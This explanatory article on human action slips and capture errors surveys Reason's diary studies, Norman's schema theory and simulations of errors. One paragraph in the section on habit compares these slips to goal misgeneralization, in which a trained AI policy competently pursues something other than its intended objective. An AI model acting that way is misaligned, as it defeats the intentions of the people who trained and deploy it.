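# Action slips and habit capture errors

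## What an action slip is

An action slip is an act that differs from what the person meant to do, although the intention was sound. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James gave a famous early description of very absent-minded people who went to the bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another and finally got into bed. Dressing for dinner and going to bed begin with the same few movements, which habitually led to bed at a later hour. James thought almost everyone had made similar slips, such as winding their watch when they took off their waistcoat in the daytime, or taking out their own latchkey at a friend's door.

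Most slips do no harm, and many pass unnoticed. How much a slip matters depends largely on where it happens. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, the psychologist James Reason compares a person who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster with an operator who works a control wrongly in a nuclear power plant. The psychology may be the same in both cases, so engineers and safety regulators study slips, as psychologists do.

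### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason classifies errors by how the action relates to the person's intention. A movement made without any intention to act is involuntary and does not count as an error. If an intended action does not go as planned, the error is a slip or a lapse. If it goes as planned but does not achieve what the person wanted, the plan was probably at fault and the error is a mistake.

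A slip is a fault of execution. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined it as performing an action that was not what the person intended. In one of his examples, a woman poured orange juice into her coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when she later went to pour coffee and saw the remains of the juice. A lapse is a fault of memory, in which the person forgets a step or an intention and does nothing in its place. Reason's example is a letter that someone meant to post but finds still on the hall table when they get home. A mistake is a fault of the plan. A driver who sets out for the fish shop on a day when it is shut has made a mistake, even if every turn on the way is correct.

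*The "Science" of Human Error*, which the University of New Mexico uses in a course on patient safety, reproduces Reason's formal 1990 definition, under which an error can be a slip or lapse whether or not the plan behind it was adequate. For example, a driver who sets out for a shop that is closed and misses the turn on the way has made a mistake in planning the trip and a slip in carrying it out.

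These categories depend on what the person intended, which an onlooker cannot see, and official bodies sometimes classify similar errors differently. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives forgetting to carry out a step in a procedure as its example of a lapse. *Human factors*, from Australia's offshore energy regulator NOPSEMA, lists missing a step in an isolation sequence as a slip. Both can be right, since a person may forget a step beforehand or unintentionally skip it while carrying out the sequence. HSE also warns that some errors do not fit a single category. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. HSE says training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which are common in highly trained procedures where people no longer need to concentrate, but it regards training based on good procedures as the key to avoiding mistakes.

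### Capture errors and omissions

A capture error is a slip in which a more frequent or better learned routine takes over from a similar one that the person intended. Norman, who classified slips by the stage between intention and movement at which they arise, called James's undressing diner the classic example. In his own example, he is driving from his university to the fish shop. The route is almost identical to his route home, so he has to remember to leave the usual route at one point. If that departure is not active enough in his mind when he reaches the critical place, he follows the usual route and finds himself "home, fishless".

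A capture error requires that the intended act and the routine overlap, and that the routine be the stronger. Frequent and recent use both strengthen a routine. In one slip Norman collected, someone who had recently been playing cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to jack, queen and king. Recency may not be essential, though. James recalled revisiting Paris after ten years away and finding himself in the street where he had gone to school for one winter. He became lost in thought, and next noticed that he was on the stairs of the house, many streets away, where he had lived at that time. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a routine unused for years can still take over when the surroundings match.

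It can be hard to tell what takes over in an action slip. Roca, García and colleagues (2018), in *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, describe a person who turns on the computer to pay bills, clicks the browser icon and starts answering emails. The person makes no wrong movement and may answer each email competently, but their purpose has changed. James's diner can be explained in two ways. The feel of taking off one garment may have set off the removal of the next, or standing half undressed in the bedroom may have brought back the purpose of going to bed, and the rest followed from that. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, contrast classic learning theories, in which the surroundings directly cue a practised response, with more recent models in which the surroundings trigger a goal and the person then pursues it with little thought.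 A single slip, however well described, does not settle which of these happened.

An omission is a step left out for any reason, as opposed to a commission, which is a step done wrongly or out of order. Reason points out that a person can overlook the need for the step while planning, forget the intention while waiting to act on it, drop the step in the middle of the sequence, or fail to notice its absence on checking. Because omissions can begin at any of these stages, he predicts that they should be the most frequent single type of error, and he reports that they are. They are also hard to notice. A wrong act tends to leave evidence, such as juice in a mug, but Norman observed that if a person forgets both the step and the intention to do it, there is little to alert anyone. Counts that depend on people noticing their own omissions are therefore probably too low. Capture errors often include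 an omission. For example, a driver who goes home out of habit when they meant to go elsewhere has left out a turn.

### Automaticity

Automaticity is the ability, gained by practice, to act with little attention. James described it as a chain. A person first attempting a sequence of movements A, B, C and D has to choose each movement over wrong alternatives and check how it feels before going on. Repetition removes the alternatives. The sensation of having done A then triggers B, the sensation of B triggers C, and the person only has to will the sequence to start. James admitted that his account of the nerves behind this was vague, but Norman's much later theory keeps the outline. In Norman's theory, a skilled person needs to specify an action only at the highest level, and its components then run largely by themselves, except at critical choice points.

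Practice can free much of a person's attention. James repeats the story of the conjuror Robert Houdin, who after a month's practice could juggle four balls while reading a book. Thirty years later, having scarcely touched the balls in between, he could still read while juggling three. Wood and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary life. In two diary studies, a watch alarm prompted participants each hour to record what they were doing, thinking and feeling. When people were doing something they did almost daily in the same setting, they were likely to be thinking about something else, and they reported less stress. During less habitual acts, their thoughts tended to stay on the task. The participants were college students reporting on their own minds, and wandering thoughts are not errors, but the studies support James's claim that practised action leaves the mind free.

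Practised people are prone to slips at the point where the intended act departs from the usual one. A novice chooses every step, including the departure, but a practised person may continue with the usual act unless they are attending at that point. Reason lists three conditions for absent-minded error: a routine task in familiar surroundings, a mind occupied by worry or distraction, and some change in the plan or the setting. Without the change, the same inattention would have done no harm.

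A practised person still checks some things. James noted that people usually ignore the sensations accompanying a habitual act but notice them at once if they go wrong, as when a familiar cupboard opens in a new way. In a capture error, these sensations don't go wrong. The buttons undo and the waistcoat comes off, and each movement feels as it does every night. Only comparing the movements with their purpose would reveal the error. Norman considered this comparison far from trivial, because an intention such as dressing for dinner is at a very different level from the movements that carry it out.

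More attention does not always prevent slips, because its timing matters more than its amount. Reason warns that consciously examining a habitual act disrupts it, and advises against concentrating on one's feet while running downstairs two stairs at a time. A check at the wrong moment can even cause an error. Someone who stops after an interruption to work out how far along they are may guess too early a point and repeat a step, or too late a point and skip one.

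### Two meanings of "habit"

In ordinary speech, a habit is something a person does regularly and without much thought. Wood and colleagues define habits more precisely as behaviours that people repeat in stable contexts. Experimental psychologists who study learning use a stricter definition, in which a habit is a response that a stimulus triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. They contrast habits with goal-directed actions, which a person or animal chooses because of the expected outcome and its current value. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) give the working criterion that an action is goal-directed if its performance changes both when its causal relation to the outcome changes and when the value of the outcome changes.

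Each half of that criterion corresponds to a test. In outcome devaluation, the experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, then makes the food undesirable, for instance by poisoning it. By this test, an animal that keeps pressing has a habit. In contingency degradation, the experimenter leaves the food alone and changes the effect of pressing. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, describe a version in which responding now prevents the reward, so anyone responding to get the reward should stop.

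A person who keeps responding does not necessarily have a habit, since they may keep pressing a key because they still want what it brings. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) argues that this explains many apparent habits in earlier experiments on people. The strict sense of habit has been difficult to use in human research generally. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) notes that habits are common in everyday life but extremely hard to elicit in the laboratory. One way around this, adopted in the 2024 meta-analysis *Bad habits–good goals?*, is to place any given response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

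The driver who arrives home without fish clearly has a habit in the everyday sense, but one missed turn does not show that he has a habit in the strict sense. That would require evidence that he still took the route when he no longer valued being at home. A capture error shows that a routine ran against the person's intention at that moment. The driver's routine may have run regardless of its outcome, or because it leads to an outcome he wants on most other days.

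A similar ambiguity arises with machines. In goal misgeneralization, a trained AI policy (the learned rule a system uses to choose its actions) stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended objective. James's diner, who undresses skillfully on the way to the wrong destination, looks similar. It is unclear whether a human routine that continues without a check on its outcome fails in the same way as such a policy or only resembles it.

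### Kinds of evidence

Slips are hard to study because they are rare on any one occasion and depend on what the person privately intended. Norman drew on roughly 1,000 incidents, about 200 of them from his own collection. He wanted each one written down immediately, with a note of what the person had been thinking, but some of the collections he borrowed from did not meet that standard. Reason observes that in official reporting, the more often a type of event happens, the less information there tends to be about its circumstances. Investigators examine a rare accident at length, while common minor deviations are reported with almost no explanation. Other methods give up some realism for control.

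| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diary | Which slips people notice in ordinary life, and what they were doing and thinking at the time | Unnoticed slips never enter the diary, and nobody counts the occasions when the act went right |
| Theory and simulation | Whether a proposed mechanism is enough to produce the slips that people report | A quite different mechanism may produce the same slips |
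| Laboratory experiment | Whether changing one condition, such as the amount of practice, changes the errors | Brief practice on an artificial task stands in for years of routine |
| Incident report | What slips lead to in real work, and which equipment and conditions surrounded them | Investigators must reconstruct the intention afterwards, and harmless slips seldom prompt an inquiry |
| Trial of a defence | Whether a design or procedure reduces errors in use | A fall in errors does not identify the mechanism behind them |
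| AI experiment | Whether a policy with a known training history keeps to its routine when the goal or setting changes | Similar behaviour in a person and a machine does not establish a similar cause |

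## Diaries and collections of everyday slips

James Reason began to study slips after making one himself. In the early 1970s he was making tea when his cat demanded food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. In *From little slips to big disasters*, a memoir chapter reposted online in 2017, he argues that the error was bizarre but not random. Both tasks were routine and called for a spoon at that moment, and the teapot, like the cat's dish, was a container. He had even flicked the spoon, as he would to dislodge sticky cat food but not dry tea leaves. He said he had little talent for laboratory experiments, so he asked people to write down their slips.

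### Reason's diary studies

Reason and his colleagues ran several diary studies between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s. *‘Oops! I can’t believe I did that!!’* (Clark, 2010), a doctoral thesis on inducing slips in the laboratory, describes two of them. In the first, 35 people spent two weeks noting each time they did something other than what they had intended, with the date, the time and the general circumstances. They reported 433 slips, or about six per person per week. In the second, 63 people kept a fuller record, describing the action they had intended, the action they performed, their mental and physical state, and their surroundings.

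According to Clark, Reason sorted these slips into four kinds: repeating a step, omitting a step, bringing in an act from another sequence, and directing the right act at the wrong object, such as trying to brush one's teeth with a comb. Reason later regrouped the slips and classed about 40% of them as strong habit intrusions, his term for capture errors. In these, the person carried out an intact, well-organised sequence that recognisably belonged to another activity. The diarists rated that activity as one they had done recently and often, and as sharing places, movements and objects with what they had meant to do.

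Reason divides other slips into place-losing errors and interference errors, but doesn't say what proportion of slips each accounts for. Place-losing errors are mostly omissions and repetitions. One diarist went to fetch a dictionary, knocked some other books off the shelf, put them back and returned to the desk without the dictionary. In an interference error, two tasks, or two parts of one task, get mixed up. Someone who had just finished a telephone call got up to greet visitors, held out a hand and said "Smith speaking".

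The 40% figure and Reason's statement that omissions are the most frequent single type of error are based on different ways of classifying errors, so they don't necessarily conflict. An omission is a missed step, while the 40% figure covers errors in which a different routine took the step's place, and a single capture error can count as both.

The slips mostly happened in familiar places that rarely change, such as kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and offices, and during tasks that the diarists rated as well practised and largely automatic. Usually the person was attending to something else at a point where the sequence of actions could branch. Other slips came from an ill-timed check on progress after an interruption.

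Reason adds four situations in which habit intrusions are especially likely:

- The person has a new goal that requires leaving a well-established routine.
- The goal is the usual one, but changed conditions call for a different way of reaching it.
- The person enters a familiar room with no clear purpose, and may clean their teeth simply because they have strayed into the bathroom.
- Something in the present surroundings resembles a highly familiar setting.

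These findings describe the slips but do not show that kitchens or distraction cause them. People do much of their routine activity in kitchens and bathrooms, so many slips would happen there even if those rooms were no riskier than others. Similarly, the diarists did not record the many times when they were distracted but made no slip.

### The strong-but-wrong pattern

Reason proposes that nearly all human errors occur when something needed for the correct act is missing, such as attention, a memory or a clear view, and that people then tend to fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and has been useful in that setting. This bias towards the most practised response is the strong-but-wrong pattern.

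In one of Reason's cases, which Norman reprints, a person who meant to get the car out stopped in the back porch and put on Wellington boots and a gardening jacket, as if to work in the garden. The porch was on the way to both the garage and the garden. Another person, leaving a library, pulled out a wallet on approaching the turnstile, despite knowing that they had nothing to pay. The sight of the turnstile apparently triggered the action.

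*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* describes a case with far worse results. In the summer of 1982, a double-decker bus in Wales lost its top deck under a low railway bridge, and six people died. The driver had taken a route that he normally drove in a single-decker. He told the inquest, "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus." Reason classes this as a strong habit intrusion. It fits the strong-but-wrong pattern well, but it is less clearly a slip. If the driver never planned a different route, he drove as he intended, and his error was failing to take into account that he was in a double-decker.

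The pattern also appears in memory. When Reason asked lecture audiences who had said, "The lamps are going out all over Europe", more than 90% of people in British audiences answered Winston Churchill. The speaker was Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, in 1914. Churchill is a sensible guess because the words suggest a British statesman on the eve of a great war, and he is the one people have heard quoted most. This is better evidence than any single anecdote because Reason could predict the wrong answer before he asked the question. However, someone recalling a quotation is trying to find the right response, whereas the person in the porch was not trying to choose anything.

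### The 2007 replication

Doctors often hear complaints of poor memory after a minor head injury or whiplash, and many of these complaints resemble ordinary absent-mindedness. To find out how often healthy people slip, Jónsdóttir and colleagues (2007), in *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, repeated Reason's study with 189 volunteers, who kept diaries for a week and recorded a mean of 6.4 slips each. Reason's first group, studied some thirty years earlier, had averaged about 6.2 a week. The agreement suggests that the method gives stable results, but the figure could still be wrong if both groups missed the same kinds of slip.

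People varied widely around that mean, with a standard deviation of 4.9. If all the volunteers had been equally prone to slips and the slips had come at random, the standard deviation would have been about 2.5, the square root of the mean. Some people must therefore slip more often than others, or keep their diaries more faithfully. Questionnaire studies from the 1980s, which Reason summarises, support the first explanation. People differed widely in how absent-minded they said they were, their spouses agreed with them, and their answers stayed fairly stable over at least 16 months. In the replication, however, the number of slips had only a weak positive correlation with scores on a memory failures questionnaire.

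In the replication, the number of slips people reported did not correlate with their perceived stress. Reason, by contrast, holds that fatigue, fear, heat and noise make errors more likely. Both could be true, because the replication compared people with one another, and the same person might still have slipped more on more stressful days.

Clark also reports that older volunteers in the replication recorded fewer slips. Reason noticed the same tendency and suggested that people rely more on lists, calendars and other reminders as they age. Older people may also have fewer occasions to depart from a routine, or may more often forget to write a slip down.

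### Norman's collection

Norman, by contrast, collected slips to build a theory of how people turn intentions into acts, so he needed varied, detailed examples but not a fixed group of people or a fixed period. The roughly 800 incidents he had not collected himself came from Reason's publications, a book, official accident reports and a set of pilot errors that Paul Fitts and Richard Jones had compiled.

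His rule that someone record each slip at once, including how it was noticed, matters because people's memories of events become neater over time. A day later, a driver may remember being deep in thought at the junction because such stories usually go that way. The borrowed pilot errors did not meet this standard.

A collection of this sort can show that a kind of slip exists, but it is a poor guide to how common that kind is, because the slips in it partly reflect the lives of the collectors. Norman had no examples of people restarting a sequence at an earlier stage, although he had seen people, himself included, try to start a car whose engine was already running. Reason had several, including one of a person who began to pour a second kettle of boiling water into a pot of freshly made tea. Most of Norman's mode errors, in which an action would have been right if the device had been in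 another state, involved computers, which few people outside laboratories like his used at the time.

The categories are uncertain too. One person in Reason's collection reached up to take off glasses they were not wearing. Norman lists this as a mode error but adds that it could equally be a capture error. He says that most slips have several causes, and that how one classifies them depends on one's theory. Another psychologist sorting the same diaries might therefore have arrived at a different share from Reason's 40%.

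### What diaries miss and what they exaggerate

Clark notes that other psychologists often criticised Reason for relying on subjective reports. The most serious difficulty with such reports is that people cannot record slips they do not notice. Norman's collection includes a person who said "badminton" when they meant table tennis, and who learned of it only because the listener asked what they were talking about. Without that question, the speaker could not have recorded the slip in a diary. *Detection of Everyday Errors* classifies nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study by how people caught them, so it cannot include any that nobody noticed.

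Memorable slips are likely to be over-represented in diaries and collections. A person will record putting cat food in a teapot but may not bother to record opening a cupboard for no reason. Retelling makes this worse. The most famous slips in English are those of the Reverend W. A. Spooner, who supposedly told a student, "You have tasted the whole worm". Norman cites reasonable evidence that Spooner often planned them. People also seem to overestimate how many slips they make when they rely on memory. Jónsdóttir and colleagues suggest that diaries can reassure patients who worry about their memory, because they record fewer slips than they had estimated.

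Diarists may also be wrong about causes. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping in an online experiment with 809 adults and everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. In both studies, people tended to overlook habit when explaining their behaviour and to give inner states such as mood more credit than the data justified. A diarist who writes "I was tired" beside a slip may be making the same mistake. This possibility weakens Reason's evidence on distraction and preoccupation more than his evidence on place and task, because people can see where they are and what they are doing.

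Finally, a diary records how many slips a person made, but not how many chances they had to make one. Six slips a week could be a high rate or a very low one, depending on how many routine actions the person carries out.

### How much of the day is routine

Researchers can also prompt people at intervals to report what they are doing, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In two diary studies, Wood and colleagues prompted 70 students every hour for one day and 209 others every hour for two days. They counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same location. Habits made up 35% of behaviours in the first study and 43% in the second, where students could list all the things they were doing at the same time. Students reported that their thoughts wandered during 60% of habits in the first study and 51% in the second.

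Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week. They distinguished two roles of habit that earlier estimates had combined: starting an action, as when someone goes for a run without deciding to, and carrying it out, as when the runner's legs move without thought. Habit started 65% of the behaviours and helped to carry out 88%, and 76% matched what the person intended.

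Wood and colleagues inferred habit from how often and where people did things, while Rebar and colleagues asked people whether they had acted automatically. The rise from 43% to 65% therefore need not mean that people now act more out of habit. Neither study measured habit in the strict laboratory sense.

Silicon Canals, a news site, reports that in the same study about 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and intended, and about 17% were triggered by habit but not intended. The 17% is not a rate of action slips, because acting without an intention differs from acting against one. Someone who picks up a phone without having planned to has not done so in place of another action they intended. The diaries also make such a high slip rate implausible, since people who went against their intentions in one behaviour out of six would record far more than one slip a day.

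### A rough rate of slips

The diaries and the sampling studies together allow a rough estimate of slips per routine action. The 6.4 slips a week in the replication equal 0.91 a day. In the second study by Wood and colleagues, students were doing 1.46 things on average when the alarm sounded, and 43% of these were habits, so about 0.63 habitual actions were in progress at any moment. Over a 16-hour waking day, that is roughly 600 minutes of habitual action. The students did not record how long their actions lasted, so converting these minutes into a number of actions requires assuming an average duration.

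| Assumed length of a routine action | Routine actions per day | Recorded slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | about 600 | 1 in 660 |
| 5 minutes | about 120 | 1 in 130 |
| 15 minutes | about 40 | 1 in 44 |

The estimate assumes that American students and the replication's volunteers lead similarly routine lives, that the sampled hours represent the whole day, that every slip happened during a routine action, and that the diarists recorded every slip. If they recorded only half, the true rates are twice as high. The largest uncertainty is how long an action lasts, which changes the estimate fifteenfold. At any of these rates, people perform the great majority of routine actions correctly.

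A more useful measure of capture errors is how often a routine takes over when a person means to depart from it. If Reason's 40% applies to the replication, its volunteers made about 0.37 capture errors a day, or one per 330 routine actions, assuming each action lasts five minutes. But in most of those actions the person meant to follow the routine, so no capture error was possible. If a person means to depart from a routine ten times a day, the routine takes over on nearly 4% of those occasions, more than ten times the rate per routine action. The ten is a guess, and the diaries did not record successful departures.

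### Why common routines intrude often

In the diaries, the intruding activity is usually one the person does often. Frequent activities would appear often among the intruders even if practice gave a routine no special tendency to take over, because they make up more of what people do.

Suppose someone makes tea on half of their visits to the kitchen and does ten other jobs there equally often, so that each accounts for 5% of visits. Sometimes they forget what they came for and repeat what they did on a past visit chosen at random, so only tea's frequency favors it. In 100 such lapses, they had come to make tea in 50 and to do another job in 50. In half of the latter, 25 in all, they make tea instead. Any single other job intrudes only about five times. Tea is therefore about five times as common an intruder as any other job, and a diary would appear to show a strong habit taking over.

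The same example shows how to tell the two explanations apart. In 25 of the 50 moments when the person had come to make tea, they do some other job instead. Without a special pull, then, slips away from the routine are exactly as common as slips towards it. If practice does strengthen a routine beyond its share of past visits, slips towards it should outnumber slips away from it. Drivers should then set out for the fish shop and arrive home more often than they set out for home and arrive at the fish shop.

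That seems likely from everyday experience, but the published results of the diaries do not settle it. The diarists rated both the intruding activity and the tasks during which they slipped as frequent. The results do not include how often they did each of the two in that setting, or how many slips occurred in each direction. In the example, the person also lost track 25 times when they had come to make tea, and made it anyway. They would not notice or record these lapses, so a diary understates how often attention fails during the most common routines. An experimenter can avoid these gaps by fixing how often people practise each act and how often they must depart from it.

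## A theory built on the collections: schemas, activation and triggers

Norman used his thousand incidents to work out how an intention turns into movement. His theory had to explain how a person can drive, talk and think about dinner at the same time, and why that person sometimes arrives home without the fish they meant to buy. He called it an activation-trigger-schema system. Norman acknowledged that each of its parts already existed in work on memory, perception and computing. The combination was new, as was its use to explain slips.

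### From intention to movement

A schema is a stored unit of knowledge that can control one action or part of one. Each schema covers a small range of actions, so any ordinary activity needs many of them. Norman treats the intention as the highest-level schema, which he calls the parent. An intention to drive home activates child schemas for steering, braking, keeping a steady speed and following the route. Each child can have its own children, down to single movements.

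Activation makes a schema ready to run but does not determine the order in which schemas run. During a drive, the braking schema has to stay ready the whole time but run only now and then. Norman therefore gives every schema trigger conditions, the circumstances in which it should run. Braking runs when the car in front slows, and turning runs when the correct corner comes into view. Trigger conditions are especially important because people usually have several intentions in progress at once, each with its own active schemas.

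The match between the situation and the trigger conditions does not have to be exact. A very active schema can run on a poor match, and a good match can make up for weak activation. Norman needed this trade-off because a system that required exact matches could not produce many of the slips he had collected. A strong habit can therefore take over when the present situation only partly resembles its usual one. In Norman's words, "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior."

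### Where slips begin

Norman sorts slips by the stage at which something goes wrong. He starts once the person has a reasonable aim, so he leaves out bad decisions about what to do, which count as mistakes rather than slips.

The person may form the intention too loosely. Someone who meant to throw a dirty T-shirt into the laundry basket threw it into the toilet, which was in a different room. Norman attributes this to an incomplete description of the target, which fitted both containers. He also places mode errors at this stage, because the person has misread the situation.

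Activation can also go wrong when a schema outside the plan gains it or a schema within the plan loses it. One of Norman's informants stood staring into the refrigerator, wondering why. The intention had faded, but the informant still finished the walk to the kitchen that it had started. Capture errors also belong to this group.

Finally, the right schemas may be active but run at the wrong moment, or never. A runner who was counting steps decided to say "Good morning" to a woman ahead, but she said it first and the runner answered, "Thirty-three."

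### The drive to the fish shop in numbers

Norman's drive to the fish shop shows how these parts work together. He specifies the route as the route home plus one departure, rather than storing it separately. The strong routine for driving home is therefore running, as it should be, when he reaches the junction, and he gets his fish only if a weaker "turn off here" schema runs at that point.

Norman gave no values for any of this, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose the schema with the higher total of activation and match wins at the junction. The route-home schema has an activation of 0.4, which stays steady while the driver follows that route, and a match of 0.5, for a total of 0.9. The turn-off schema starts with an activation of 1.0, loses half of it every ten minutes, and normally has a match of 0.5. A reminder restores its activation to 1.0.

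| Situation | Turn-off schema at the junction | Route home | Driver arrives at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute drive to the junction | 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00 | 0.90 | Fish shop |
| Heavy traffic, fifteen minutes | 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 | 0.90 | Home |
| Fifteen minutes, and a passenger mentions fish on setting out | 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85 | 0.90 | Home |
| Fifteen minutes, and a passenger mentions fish at the junction | 1.00 + 0.50 = 1.50 | 0.90 | Fish shop |
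| Ten minutes, but darkness hides the turning | 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 | 0.90 | Home |
| Fifteen minutes, with a large shop sign at the turning | 0.35 + 0.70 = 1.05 | 0.90 | Fish shop |

With these values, capture occurs once the drive to the junction takes more than about 13 minutes. By then, the intention to leave the usual route has faded enough to be weaker than the route home, even if the route home has grown no stronger. A reminder on setting out achieves nothing because the intention is still fresh, and a reminder after the junction comes too late for the turn.

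Someone who has just moved to the area, and has had little practice on the route home, might have an activation of only 0.2 for it. They could then drive for about 23 minutes before the route-home schema overrode the turn-off schema. In this example, the experienced driver makes the error because he has learned the route home better, not because his memory for the fish is worse.

### Competition and attention

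Norman's article does little to explain which of two active schemas runs. *Attention to Action* (1980), a report by Norman and the British psychologist Tim Shallice, filled this gap with a process called contention scheduling. Schemas that need the same hand, or would otherwise interfere with each other, inhibit one another, which widens any small difference in their activation. A schema runs when its activation passes a threshold, and that threshold may fall as the person uses the schema more.

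Once a schema is running, it continues even if its activation drops, until it reaches its goal or something blocks it or actively switches it off. That would explain why a driver who misses one junction can end up driving all the way home, and why James's diner kept undressing after he took off his waistcoat.

Norman and Shallice add a second mechanism, supervisory attention, which monitors what the person is doing. It influences actions only by raising or lowering the activation of schemas, and its effect disappears when the person's attention moves elsewhere. In the fifteen-minute drive above, attention at the junction that added 0.1 to the turn-off schema and took 0.1 from the route home would change the totals to 0.95 and 0.80, and the driver would turn.

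According to Norman and Shallice, people need this kind of control when they are planning, dealing with something that has gone wrong, doing something new or dangerous, or resisting a strong habit. People also need it to leave out one step of a familiar sequence, because they have to suppress that step and may do it anyway if their attention lapses for a moment. One of the two researchers had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but ate it after a brief lapse.

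Paying attention does not always prevent interference. In the Stroop test, people have to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, and the word keeps interfering. Norman and Shallice take this as a case in which a stimulus triggers a schema so strongly that deliberate attention cannot fully offset it.

Norman and Shallice also drew on patients with damage to the frontal lobes. In a card-sorting test, these patients tend to keep sorting by the old rule even after the tester tells them it is wrong, yet they are also unusually distractible. A loss of supervisory attention would explain both of these seemingly opposite symptoms. If one schema is much stronger than the rest, the patient cannot stop it, and if several are about equally strong, the patient drifts between them. However, Norman and Shallice fitted this explanation to symptoms that clinicians had already described.

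### Simulated typists and controllers

Turning a verbal theory into a working program can reveal gaps in it. Rumelhart and Norman (1981), in *An Activation-Trigger-Schema Model for the Simulation of Skilled Typing*, built a program that typed by these principles. A schema for the word *very* activates one schema for each keypress. Each keypress schema inhibits those after it, so the schema for the first letter is normally the most active. All the active schemas pull the fingers towards their keys at once, in proportion to their activation. The program strikes a key when its schema is the most active and the finger is close enough. Rumelhart and Norman added random noise to the activation levels, so the program sometimes typed letters in the wrong order.

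They gave the program a text of just over 2,000 words. For the 66 most common pairs of letters, its timing correlated at about 0.86 with the average timing of six human typists. When it swapped two letters, the letters belonged to different hands in 76% of cases, about the same as for the human typist they compared it with. This is good evidence for the theory because they had built in no special mechanism for swapping letters. Presumably two fingers on different hands can both be in position at once, so a small disturbance in activation is enough to send the wrong one first.

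The program also typed errors such as *bokk* for *book*, but these are weaker evidence because Rumelhart and Norman had given it a separate schema for doubling, only loosely attached to a letter, to explain errors of that kind. They also set the noise so high that the program made an error about every 30 keystrokes, whereas their typist swapped letters about once in 1,800. The simulation therefore supports the theory's account of which errors occur, but not of how often they occur. Rumelhart and Norman list capture errors among the phenomena of skilled typing, but not among the main errors they report from the program.

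Noise also helps explain why the same driver on the same road usually remembers the fish shop but occasionally forgets it. Suppose the difference between the two totals varies randomly from day to day, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ten-minute drive then ends at home about 16% of the time, and the fifteen-minute drive about 68%.

Freed and Remington, of NASA's Ames Research Center, set out to predict capture errors. *A conceptual framework for predicting error in complex human-machine environments* describes APEX, a simulated operator meant to show designers where their equipment invites such errors. APEX uses fading activation somewhat differently from Norman. Freed and Remington assume that people can retrieve only one item from memory at a time, so checking memory for one task delays every other task. For routine matters, people save the effort by taking things to be as usual. A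 capture error happens when things are not as usual and the person does not check. Freed and Remington note that people often recognise such errors soon afterwards, which suggests that the memory was intact and they had not tried to retrieve it.

Their example is an air traffic controller who learns that the left of two runways is closed. For the next ten minutes, the simulated controller checks memory before choosing a runway. After that, it goes back to assuming that both are open, unless something renews the checking. In busy periods, the radar screen shows a line of aircraft to one runway and none to the other, which looks odd and reminds the controller of the closure. In quiet periods, neither runway has a line, so nothing renews the checking, and after the ten minutes the controller sends a heavy aircraft to the longer, closed runway.

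Freed and Remington thus predict an error that is more likely when there is less work. They suggest showing a symbol for the closed runway only when traffic is light, when the controller needs it and the screen has room for it. They also propose that experienced people learn how long to keep checking, and that the best period is roughly the expected length of the unusual condition or the usual gap between reminders, whichever is shorter. If so, people used to frequent reminders will stop checking early and be more prone to the error when the reminders disappear.

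The scenario is hypothetical, however, and Freed and Remington report no comparison with real controllers. They also chose the ten minutes themselves. The error they simulate fits the idea of a capture error only loosely, because the simulated controller does what it decided to do, but bases that decision on an outdated assumption, like the bus driver who forgot that he was in a double-decker.

### Models without schemas

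The psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951 that a chain of movements like the one James described is not enough to explain a sequence of actions, because the same action can lead to different next steps on different occasions. Taking off a waistcoat may come before putting on a clean shirt or going to bed. Something must therefore keep track of the larger activity, and in Norman's theory the parent schema does this.

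In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, Botvinick and Plaut (2004) argued that people can keep track of their place in a task without stored schemas. They trained a recurrent network, a set of simple connected units whose state at each step feeds into the next, to carry out an everyday task. The network received a description of its surroundings and produced an action. No unit stood for the task as a whole or for any part of it. The network's record of what it had done so far was spread across the activity of all its internal units, and its knowledge of every sequence was stored in the same connections. When they degraded this record, the network made errors like everyday slips and those of patients with apraxia, who have trouble carrying out familiar sequences of actions.

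Their target was a group of models with an explicit hierarchy. The most developed was a simulation of coffee-making that Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice had published in 2000, which put contention scheduling to work. Botvinick and Plaut acknowledged that it reproduced many kinds of slip, but they had several objections:

- Its designers had built the hierarchy in by hand. To learn a schema, a person would need to know where a sequence starts and ends, and knowing that often depends on already having learned the sequence.
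- It delayed each step until the earlier ones were complete, without a mechanism for working out that they were.
- It needed one kind of damage to produce omissions and a different kind to produce repetitions.
- It did not reproduce the finding that patients who make more errors overall also make a larger proportion of omissions.

They added the example of a waiter who serves coffee every morning to three regulars. One takes no sugar, one takes one scoop and one takes two. If the waiter has a single schema for adding sugar, it cannot vary with the customer. If he has three, the schemas don't reflect how similar the actions are. A network can treat them as variations on one action because it has no separate unit for each.

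Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, replied with a detailed critique that compared the network with their own model. They argued that schemas and goals cause behaviour, whereas Botvinick and Plaut held that, at least in routine behaviour, schemas and goals only describe it. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, answered that several of the criticisms concerned superficial details of how they had built the network rather than its principles.

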